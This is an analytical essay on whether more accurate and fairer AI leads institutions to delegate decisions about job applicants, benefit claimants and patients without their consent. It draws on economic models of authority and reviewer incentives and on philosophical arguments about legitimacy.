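# Whether more accurate and fairer AI leads people to hand over decisions, including other people's

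## The argument that better AI leads to more delegation

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices have long used statistical software to help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or a benefit. General-purpose AI systems, which can read a case file and answer in ordinary language, have extended the practice to almost any decision that someone can put into words. Often the software advises and a person decides. *Delegation* means letting an AI system's output settle a consequential decision with little or no independent checking, even if a person officially makes the decision.

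Critics of automated decisions have mostly objected that the systems make mistakes and treat some groups worse than others. Developers can work on both faults, and the objections weaken as they succeed. This progress helps anyone a worse system would have wronged, but it may also lead people to hand over many more decisions, including decisions about patients, job applicants and benefit claimants whom nobody consulted.

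Parts of this worry are fairly old. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2018), Powles and Nissenbaum complained that the pursuit of measurable fairness had narrowed thinking in ethics, law and the media, and warned that success in reducing bias could have perverse consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) similarly says that a language model's false statements can become more dangerous as the model becomes more truthful, because users who find it right on familiar subjects come to trust it on others.

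### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Higher accuracy and fairness lower the expected cost of delegating a decision and remove the usual objections to it.
2. People and institutions respond by delegating more and checking less.
3. Many of them are deciding about other people, or on other people's behalf.
4. Those other people often have not agreed to the delegation and cannot realistically refuse it.

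The conclusion is that improvement in AI widens *unconsented delegation*, unless a law, a professional rule or the design of the system prevents it.

The conclusion is about how many people are affected, not whether they are worse off. A claimant who gets a correct answer in a day instead of a wrong one in three months is still counted if she did not consent to the delegation. The premises do not establish whether anyone has wronged her, which is a moral question.

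The argument also has a logical gap. Its conclusion follows only if the additional decisions people hand over as AI improves include some of the many that affect other people. If better systems only led people to delegate more of their own travel bookings, all four premises could be true and unconsented delegation would not increase.

### Whose decision it is

Some delegation affects mainly the person who delegates. Someone who lets a chatbot choose between two phone contracts, for example, bears the loss if the advice is bad. People appear to be selective about which of these personal tasks they hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over, most of them personal in this sense. Respondents were more willing to automate communication and travel than anything related to their health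 or profession, and those who feared that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation.

The situation is different when an institution hands over a decision about somebody else. Suppose a supermarket chain lets screening software reject applicants for shop work, and the manager reads only the applications that pass. The chain is the *decision-maker*, entitled to choose its staff, and the applicant is the *decision subject*, who lives with the result. She may not know that the software exists. If she does, refusing to be screened by it probably means giving up her chance at the job. In similar disputes, patients have sued American health insurers over the use of algorithms in coverage decisions.

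People also make *surrogate decisions*, which are decisions on behalf of someone who cannot make them. A daughter must say whether her father, who can no longer communicate after a stroke, would want a feeding tube, and she goes with the answer an AI system produces from his old letters and messages. The standard is what he would have chosen. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning (the recording of a person's wishes for future medical treatment), notes that human proxies are expected under policy to follow the patient's wishes but often reinterpret or override them under stress or conflict. A system that predicted the father's choice better than his daughter could would therefore be attractive. He cannot consent at the bedside, but he could have done so years earlier, an option the job applicant rarely has.

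### When asking for information becomes delegation

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish delegation from ordinary chatbot use. They say a person delegates when an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing enters a consequential decision and the person does little to verify it, compares it with few alternatives, or deliberates less than they otherwise would. Someone who asks a chatbot about the symptoms of appendicitis isn't necessarily delegating, but someone who stays at home with a bad stomach ache because the chatbot advised against seeing a doctor probably is.

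Under this definition, a person can delegate a decision even if the system never acts on its own and the person presses every button and signs every letter. A caseworker who picks carefully among three options may also have delegated a good deal of the decision if the software chose those options.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that researchers could observe the difference by checking whether users follow a recommendation that conflicts with their own prior view or with expert advice. Researchers could also measure how long users weigh the options, whether they seek a second opinion, and whether they will justify the decision in their own words. Little research of this kind exists. Most of the studies Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and they say that widespread delegation in their sense remains unproven. Their article deals mainly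 with people who give up their own deliberation. Extending its argument to applicants and claimants requires the additional claims in premises 3 and 4.

### Why improvement would lower the cost

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a system's output is correct by a stated standard. The standard matters because a program can accurately identify which applicants a firm hired in the past but be useless for identifying who would do the job well.

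A little algebra shows what accuracy does to the incentive to delegate. Let *p*ᴴ be the chance that a human gets a decision wrong, *p*ᴬ the chance that the AI system does, *L* the harm from a wrong decision, and *c* the extra cost of having a human decide. Delegation is cheaper overall when

*p*ᴬ*L* < *p*ᴴ*L* + *c*.

Greater accuracy shrinks the left side. But a decision-maker who judges someone else usually bears only a share *s* of the harm, so what it compares is

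(*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴴ)*sL* < *c*.

In an invented case, a wrongful rejection costs an applicant £10,000, a human screener errs 20% of the time, the software errs 30% of the time, and human screening costs £15 more per application. An employer that bears a cost equal to 1% of the applicant's loss expects to lose an extra £10 per application by using the worse software but saves £15, so it delegates. An employer that weighed the whole loss would wait until the software's error rate fell to about 20%.

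If this is right, premise 1 applies mainly to decision-makers who take errors seriously, either from conscience or because a court might hold them liable. Careless institutions already had enough reason to delegate when the systems were poor, so improvements should mainly affect institutions like a hospital that held back because the software was not good enough.

*Fairness* here means the absence of unjustified differences in outcomes or errors between groups. Measures of fairness can conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Narayanan (2025) recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that journalists at ProPublica found COMPAS's false alarm rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The program still met another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the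 same probability of reoffending in both groups.

Evidence of fairness already helps to sell such systems. Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software advertise the bias audits their products have passed, but none that he knows of has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. He also argues that even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it would still help courts to jail people for crimes they have not committed, based on a score that defendants can hardly understand or contest. Removing the disparity would remove the objection that moves the public most, but it would not address the others. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic likewise concede that a good result on their own tests is not sufficient grounds for using a model in high-risk decisions.

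### Why people would check less

Improvements in AI can only change behaviour if people notice them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were more likely to hand it the decision. Under one set of conditions, they revised their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence warranted. This gives some support to premise 2, but delegation follows perceived accuracy, which may be lower or higher than actual accuracy.

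Checking less is often sensible, as with a pocket calculator. The problem is *over-reliance*, also called automation bias, which means accepting an output that one should have rejected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying on language models beyond their capabilities. As a system improves, fewer of its outputs should be rejected, so over-reliance may become rarer even as people delegate more.

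More accurate software can still lead to more wrong decisions if people stop checking its output. If software gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches four in five of those errors, 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If a new version gets only 3% of cases wrong but the reviewer stops checking, that figure rises to 3%.

The usual remedy is *human review*, in which a person can examine and change an AI output before or after it takes effect. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that review can become a rubber stamp when reviewers are short of time or have too many outputs to check, and they ask whether the reviewer has the time, information and incentive to disagree. Narayanan sees a commercial reason for weak review, which is that customers buy the software in large part to avoid paying for human involvement. He describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors surface,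 point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision.

Consent raises a further difficulty because people rarely consented to the old arrangements either. Applicants, for example, do not choose their interviewers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to a difference in accountability for users seeking advice. A person who relies on a doctor or lawyer can question the advice and has some recourse if it is negligent, whereas someone who relies on a language model may have neither option. This difference seems to extend to people subject to an institution's decisions when it replaces an official who would hear an appeal with a system that cannot. The difference is much weaker when the institution keeps the appeals process and staffs it properly.

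### The official statement of the concern

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an agreed international position. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists risks to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them, among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues say that people over-rely on automated systems partly because they take mental shortcuts and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. They cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. If that result generalises, reviewers may lose the skill they need to review decisions. Bengio and colleagues also point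 out that people delegate because it is convenient, so a rule that forces them to do without AI goes against their own wishes.

Most of that chapter is about users. It mentions only briefly that AI can affect people's autonomy by influencing institutions' decisions about them, as with the applicant and the claimant. The 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition has a narrower scope that excludes it, so the report does not examine what happens to delegation as systems become fairer. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI system actively evading control from passive loss of control, in which society gives control away by relying on AI for its decisions. They say it is highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social harm. The official position therefore gives moderate support to premise 2 but offers little on consent.

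Companies list a similar risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines loss of human agency and autonomy to include delegating key decisions to AI systems. One example is a warning by the software firm Salesforce that an automated system might send emails no sales manager had reviewed.

### What would count against the argument

The most serious alternative explanation is cost. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor suspect that many employers who buy unproven hiring tools do not care whether they work, since traditional interviews are not very effective either and the software saves money. If institutions adopt bad systems as quickly as good ones, delegation without consent will still spread, but better AI will not be the cause, and anyone who wants to limit it would need to look at budgets and liability. A fair test would compare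 similar institutions with systems of different quality at the same price.

People might also resist accurate systems. *Algorithm aversion* is the preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, and it can set in after people see the algorithm make a mistake. Wheeler and colleagues review research on this, as well as studies in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's. In their own survey, people who trusted the AI agent more or expected greater savings tended to want more automation, yet many respondents wanted to let the agent do much of the work and keep the final say themselves. If they kept the final say in practice, premise 2 would be wrong or at least overstated. A survey cannot show whether they would still use it after the agent had been right many times.

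Finally, decision subjects might welcome the change. Someone who expects an official to be prejudiced may prefer AI, and if most decision subjects would agree when asked, the lack of formal consent seems more like an oversight than a harm.

People would often have good reason to delegate decisions to better AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot find or afford a professional, and they want every case of delegation judged against what would have happened without it. The same technology may supplement a doctor for one patient and replace the doctor for another. The gain could be large in bail decisions. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, and also reduced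 racial disparities. A defendant released under such a system is unlikely to object that he was not consulted. But Narayanan also cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents judged even short detention so harmful that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

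## Economic models of who decides when the AI improves

According to Premise 2, people hand over more decisions and check less as a system gets better. Economists have long studied a similar question about how much a boss should leave to a capable subordinate and how closely to check what the subordinate proposes. Recent models put an AI system into this relationship. They can't show that real people hand over more and check less as AI improves, but they do show when a sensible person would, without any laziness or misplaced trust. They also identify conditions under which the premise fails.

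### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have rights over a company's board but limited control of it. The board may in turn follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

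A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if she hasn't studied the options, she may replace a decent proposal with a terrible one. So as long as his interests aren't too far from hers, she does best to approve what he proposes. He then has real authority, while she keeps only formal authority. This is more likely when she has too many decisions to make, because she has little time to learn about each.

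The model also shows how much the superior gains by informing herself. Let *B* be her payoff from her best option, *e* the chance that her subordinate has found something worth proposing, and α the fraction of *B* that she gets from his favourite option. Being informed is then worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. If the subordinate finds something half the time and his favourite gives her 80% of her best payoff, that is 0.6*B*. If he finds something 90% of the time and his favourite gives her 95%, it is about 0.15*B*.

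Aghion and Tirole wrote their formula for human subordinates, but it applies equally well to screening software. An employer has less reason to search for candidates herself when the software finds a suitable one more often, or when its candidates better match what she wants. She can then lose real authority over hiring while keeping the formal right to decide.

When a superior examines the options less closely, she overrules her subordinate less often. If the subordinate is human, this has a compensating benefit, because he has more reason to work hard at finding good options. Software doesn't need this incentive, but the people who work alongside it do.

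### A manager, an employer and an AI system

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to this case in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their version, a principal allocates the right to decide between a human agent and an AI system. Suppose the principal is a supermarket chain with one job to fill and the agent is the hiring manager.

Hiring the chain's favourite candidate gives the chain *B* and the manager β*b*. Hiring the manager's favourite, a different candidate, gives the manager *b* and the chain α*B*. The congruence parameters α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how content each side is with the other's choice. The remaining candidates are so bad for both sides that picking blindly is worse than leaving the job empty, which gives both zero.

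At first nobody knows which candidate is which. The manager finds out with probability *e*, his effort, and the personal burden of that effort, *g*(*e*), rises ever more steeply. The AI finds out with probability *E*, its capability, without any added burden, and in that case it picks the chain's favourite. The chain first gives the final say to either the manager or the AI. The manager, who knows *E*, then chooses his effort. Finally, the one without the final say reports its findings to the other, who chooses the candidate.

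If the AI has the final say, the manager's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing:

chain: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

manager: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

If the manager has the final say, he picks his own favourite when he knows who it is and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion:

chain: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

manager: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

The manager adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it brings in. Writing *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that last bit of effort, the two first-order conditions are

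AI authority: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

human authority: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*.

A higher *E* shrinks the right-hand side of both, so the manager works less as the AI improves, whoever has the final say. When the AI has authority, he works less because his findings count less often. When he has authority, his findings always count, but finding nothing does less harm if he has a good suggestion to fall back on. Because β is at most 1, he works at least as hard under his own authority as under the AI's, and any effort lost when the AI takes over is a drawback of giving it authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people reduce their effort when they see confident AI predictions.

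Leaving the manager with all his formal authority may therefore preserve very little of his actual control over decisions. If β = 1, so that he is perfectly happy with the option the chain prefers, and *b* = 1, *E* = 0.9 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, his effort is 0.1. He then decides from his own findings in 10% of cases and adopts the AI's suggestion in 81%. In the other 9%, neither has found anything.

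### What a less biased AI does to effort

Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes recommends the wrong option. With probability μ it recommends the chain's favourite, and otherwise it recommends someone who is worth only β̄*b* to the manager, where β̄ is no higher than β. Under AI authority this makes no difference to his effort. Under human authority the condition becomes

*g*′(*e*) = [1 − *E*(μβ + (1 − μ)β̄)]*b*.

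Suppose *E* = 0.5, β = 0.8, β̄ = 0.2 and the cost of effort is the same. If half of the AI's recommendations are of the wrong kind, the manager's effort is 0.75. Without the bias, effort falls to 0.6 because the AI is a better fallback.

"Bias" here means departing from what the principal wants, not unfairness between groups. If the chain prefers to hire men, software that reliably picks men is unbiased in this sense. The result carries over to fairness only for a manager who dislikes unfair recommendations enough to look for alternatives, since fairer software removes a reason for him to look. But the hiring manager in Athey and colleagues' own example may want to discriminate by race or gender. Fairer software would make him work harder to find his own candidate, because he wants to avoid the fair recommendation. The model therefore gives considerable support to the accuracy half of premise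 2, but its support for the fairness half depends on what the reviewer cares about.

### A better AI can leave the employer worse off

The chain can lose more from the manager's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. Suppose α = 0.9, so the manager is fairly loyal, and let *b* = *B* = 1 with effort cost *e*²/2. Under AI authority, his effort is 1 − *E* and the chain gets *E* + 0.9(1 − *E*)². The last two columns of the table show the results if the manager keeps the final say and β = 0.5.

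| AI capability *E* | Effort, AI decides | Chain's payoff, AI decides | Effort, manager decides | Chain's payoff, manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.60 | 0.860 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.900 | 0.56 | 0.895 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.53 | 0.924 |

The model assumes that the marginal cost of effort rises to infinity as success approaches certainty. This cost function relaxes that assumption, which is why a manager without AI succeeds every time in the first row. Athey and colleagues use the same function in their own illustration.

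An AI that finds the right candidate half the time is much worse for the chain than no AI, because the manager puts in less effort and the chain loses more from this than it gains from the AI. If the chain can choose freely, it does best without AI until the AI's capability reaches about 0.89, and above that it does best to give the AI the final say. Having the manager decide with AI advice, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, is never the best of the three arrangements in this example. If the chain can't stop the manager from using AI, perhaps because he has a chatbot on his phone, it can only choose who has the final say, and it does better to give that to the AI once capability passes 0.875.

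These figures compare payoffs. Athey and colleagues end their own comparison with (1 − α)(1 − 2*E*)*B*, which is the difference between the two arrangements in the marginal benefit of a better AI. For the case they consider, β = 1, the difference in payoffs is *E*(1 − *E*)(1 − α)*B*, which favours the AI at every capability between 0 and 1. Anyone who read the first expression as a difference in payoffs would wrongly conclude that the manager should decide once *E* passes 0.5.

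One of their results holds however burdensome the manager finds effort. If the AI finds the right answer at least as reliably as the manager serves the chain's interests (*E* ≥ α), the AI should have the final say, no matter how diligent the manager is. With the manager in charge, the chain gets α*B* when he succeeds and *EB* when he fails and takes advice, so on average it gets at most *EB*. With the AI in charge, the chain gets *EB* plus whatever the manager adds.

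This supports premise 2, with a large qualification. A sufficiently good AI takes over, but before it reaches that point, an employer who needs human effort may turn down an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4. Athey and colleagues describe employers who would rationally choose an "unreliable" AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose suggestions the staff dislike, to keep people working. The model leaves out pressures such as having to justify buying a less reliable AI.

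### When a reviewer stops checking

In hiring, the manager searches for a candidate of his own, but many reviewers only check the system's outputs for errors. Suppose each error that a reviewer in a benefits office lets through costs her £100 in reprimands and rework. She catches 80% of errors in the cases she checks, and each check takes £2 worth of her time. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, a check saves her 0.8 × £100 × *p* on average, or £80*p*. That is more than £2 only if *p* is above 2.5%, so she checks everything while the system's accuracy is below 97.5% and nothing once it is higher.

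Over 10,000 cases, a system that is 97.4% accurate makes 260 errors. The person checking for errors catches 208 of them, and 52 get through. An upgrade to 97.6% accuracy cuts the errors to 240, but she has stopped checking, so all 240 get through. At 99% accuracy, if she still doesn't check, 100 get through.

A small improvement can thus more than quadruple the number of wrong decisions that reach people, even when everyone behaves rationally. The upgrade leaves the reviewer slightly better off, because her total cost falls from £25,200 (£20,000 of checking and £5,200 for missed errors) to £24,000. Further improvement brings the errors down again, and above about 99.5% accuracy fewer get through than when she checked everything. The case against unchecked AI based purely on its mistakes is therefore strong at 97.6% accuracy but weak at 99.9%.

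The cut-off is sharp partly because of the assumption that all cases look alike. A real reviewer would probably first stop checking the cases that seem easy and keep checking those that seem odd, which would make the cut-off more gradual. The effect would be smaller if the errors were hidden among the cases that seem easy.

### Paying people to stay alert

The institution could respond by paying reviewers to keep checking the AI's work, but this is expensive and becomes more so as the AI improves. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

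In a simple model, an institution can't observe how hard a reviewer looks, so it pays her a bonus *R* for each case that ends up correct. Effort *e* catches an AI error with probability *e* and costs her *e*²/2. Looking harder raises her pay only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability *p*, so she chooses *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the institution must offer a bonus of 8 per case if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Her effort costs her 0.32 per case at all three error rates, and she earns nearly all of her bonuses on cases the AI got right.

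Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the difficulty is general. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers also depend only on whether outputs are correct. Under any such scheme, the required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly.

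The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. An institution that could fine its reviewers would get the same effort for a modest wage. But if the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the fine for one missed error would have to be 80, which is 250 times the reviewer's cost of effort. Few people would take that job, and fewer could pay the fine.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which Wharton wrote with the help of generative AI to summarize Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three things rational managers might do instead: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Only full reliance is the delegation that premise 2 predicts, and the other two responses work against it. Which response institutions choose is an empirical question, but full reliance looks most tempting when someone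 else bears the consequences of the failures.

The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable everywhere. In the benefits office, the reviewer gave up checking because a random case was hardly ever worth it. If she knew that most of the 240 errors were in the 1,000 cases involving self-employed claimants, she would keep checking those. With an error rate of, say, 20% in those cases, each check would be worth £16 to her.

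Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call sentinel auditing. The institution plants errors in a small share of cases whose right answer it already knows, and pays a bonus to reviewers who catch them. The reviewer's reward for looking then depends on how many errors the institution plants, however few the AI makes. If the institution plants them in 5% of cases and wants an effort of 0.8, it must pay 16 for each one caught. This averages 0.64 per case, whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in a million.

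Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine past mistakes. They developed the scheme for data labelling, where a correct label exists. In calculations, it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 80% with a political survey and 70% with a protein dataset. Those savings assume that workers respond to incentives exactly as in the model, so they are weak evidence of how real reviewers would behave. A benefits office would also have to stop the planted mistake before the letter goes out, and for many contested claims nobody knows the right answer in advance.

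Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on rare errors. In their model, AI makes all work easier, but merely acceptable work more so than careful work. Suppose careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 10, while casual work succeeds 80% of the time and costs 6. If the firm pays only for success, it must pay at least 20 to make careful work worthwhile, which is the cost difference of 4 divided by the 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of being paid. If AI lowers the costs to 9 and 2, the firm must pay at least 35. It may instead stop paying for judgement and verification and redesign the job around work that is good enough. For the person a decision is about, the result could look a lot like delegation, even though no one chose to trust the AI.

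### Workers who cannot check well

In the models above, the institution chooses who decides, but in practice an employee often makes that choice by quietly pasting the case into a chatbot. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs the chance of success against the time each option takes. The institution also cares about success, usually more than the worker does, but it doesn't control the choice.

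In the basic version, the worker delegates either everything or nothing, because for a given amount of checking, each additional bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss. A tiny change in the AI can therefore switch him from one to the other. In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, values success at 14 more than failure, and has no useful ability to spot the AI's errors. Delegating saves him effort he values at 1.25. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, the lower success rate would lose him 1.4 on average, so he does the work himself. If the AI improves to 67%, that loss shrinks to 1.12, which is less than the effort saved, so he delegates everything. The success rate then drops from 75% to 67%. The worker is better off, but the institution and anyone relying on the work are worse off.

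For people who are good at checking, AI access instead raises quality, and it can bring slow but discerning workers up to the institution's standard. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify matters more than speed once AI does much of the work. When they add a penalty that rises as people delegate more heavily, the sudden switch becomes gradual, but the quality of weak checkers' work still falls.

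Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician from a collection of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time per case on average. The AI alone matched them in 14. This is the pattern the model describes, but the result comes from one person and a difference of two cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration rather than a test.

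### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can cheaply do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Human verification then becomes the scarce input, and firms find it "privately rational" to deploy unverified systems.

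Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of competent checkers may shrink. People learn to spot errors by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer juniors will become experts. Existing experts may lose the skill too, as the fall in doctors' unaided tumour detection suggests. Catalini and colleagues also don't think AI can simply check other AI, because systems with the same blind spots will approve one another's mistakes.

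The claim depends on how fast the cost of checking falls. In the benefits office, a tool that cut the cost of a check from £2 to 40p, perhaps by highlighting the payslip that a decision relied on, would keep the reviewer checking until the system was 99.5% accurate. If checking gets cheaper at least as fast as errors get rarer, she never stops. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to get cheaper more slowly than that, which seems likely for long and complicated work that may take a person hours to check. A decision about a single claimant is often much easier to check, provided the office keeps the documents and gives someone the time, so their forecast for the economy shouldn't be treated as evidence about any particular benefits office.

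### Whose losses the models count

The hiring model includes no job applicants. Athey and colleagues count payoffs to the principal and the agent, and Huang and colleagues count payoffs to the worker and the institution. An applicant's or claimant's losses count only to the extent that one of these parties bears them.

This bears on a gap in the original argument, which left open whether the additional delegation would include decisions about other people. Suppose a wrongly refused benefit costs the claimant £1,000, while the reviewer bears £100 as before. If the claimant could check her own decision with the same skill and at the same £2 cost, she would keep checking until the system was 99.75% accurate. The reviewer stops at 97.5%. Between those two levels of accuracy, people would therefore still check decisions about themselves but no longer check decisions about others. At 97.6%, not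 checking 10,000 cases saves the reviewer £20,000 of effort and costs the claimants an additional £192,000. The prediction is weaker for careless institutions, which would have stopped checking at a much lower level of accuracy.

Some economists do count harm to outsiders. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how the law should divide liability between an AI system's manufacturer and its user when a prediction harms a third party. Catalini and colleagues treat the risks that unverified systems impose on society as a cost that firms don't pay, and recommend liability rules to correct this. In the benefits office, raising the reviewer's cost per missed error from £100 to £1,000 would move her stopping point to 99.75%, the point the claimant would want.

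Even then, nobody would have asked the claimant. Aghion and Tirole's model includes something like consent, but only for the employee. He can refuse the job, so a firm that takes over decisions he cares about, such as what he wears, has to pay him more. It often leaves those decisions to him because that is cheaper. A claimant may care far more about her benefit than an employee cares about his clothes, but she has no wage to bargain over and usually no other benefits office to go to, so the office saves nothing by giving her a say.

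## Whether accuracy gives a right to decide for other people

Suppose the benefits office's software is right more often than its staff. Economic models can show how that affects the office's costs, but not whether anyone is entitled to use the software to settle a claimant's case. People often infer that entitlement from the software's accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the Awful Human Argument, which holds that human decisions are often bad and machines can do better, so more decisions should go to machines. They quote several legal scholars who share this optimism, including Cass Sunstein, who says that algorithms can remove "noise", the unwanted variability in human judgements, and counteract cognitive biases.

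Solove and Matsumi mostly dispute the claim that machines decide better than people. They say software does a different job from a human decision-maker because it relies only on what it can count. A database might record that a claimant missed three appointments but not that she was nursing her mother. This objection has lost some force now that language models can read her letter explaining why. We can therefore grant that the software is more accurate and ask what follows.

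### The missing premise

Written out, the inference needs a second step that people rarely state:

1. The system is right more often than the person who now decides.
2. Whoever is right more often is entitled to decide.
3. So the system, or whoever runs it, is entitled to decide.

The philosopher David Estlund calls the second step the expert/boss fallacy. He argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than her patients, yet her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent.

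Estlund also points to religion. If knowing the truth justified power, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. He concludes that expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. These people don't have to be right, but crazy or vicious views don't count. In a debate in Cato Unbound (2006), he applied this test to rule by economists. Researchers control for the biases they know about, such as those of race or class, but a reasonable citizen may suspect that educated people share other biases that nobody has thought of yet. A citizen could have the same suspicion about an AI system that has passed every existing bias test.

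Estlund's opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also argued that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate.

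Some AI might pass Estlund's test. Software that reads X-rays, for example, could build a public record so good that no reasonable person would dispute its expertise. But even undisputed expertise may not give a right to decide for other people. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) imagine someone with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively. He cares about her and would manage her money better than she does, but he still has no right to manage it. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who holds power from how it is used and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how power is used, while legitimacy, meaning moral permission to hold power over someone, concerns who holds it.

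The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have the vote, according to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. On this view, incompetence can be a reason to take power away. A court that keeps jailing the wrong people when a much better method is available may well lose its right to decide. That still doesn't show who should replace it, since either better judges or software would fix the problem.

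A procedure's authority depends partly on its accuracy, because fairness alone is not enough. Estlund asks why, if only fairness mattered, countries don't replace elections with a coin toss, in which everyone has equal influence because no one has any. He prefers the model of a jury. People should respect its verdict even when it is wrong, because trials tend to get the answer right and reasonable people can agree that they do. A legitimate procedure must therefore be reasonably accurate, but it needn't be the most accurate one available. Like the coin toss, a program that rejected job applicants at random would treat every group alike, but no applicant would have reason to respect its decisions.

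### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapted Estlund's argument to software. By *algocracy* he means a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. People may still supervise the system. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
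2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Anyone who judges a procedure only by its results will reject the first premise. Danaher replies that such a person might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. But he also rejects the opposite view, that only the procedure matters, because a respectful process can lead to terrible decisions. He favours a mixed view, in which better results can make up for some loss of understanding.

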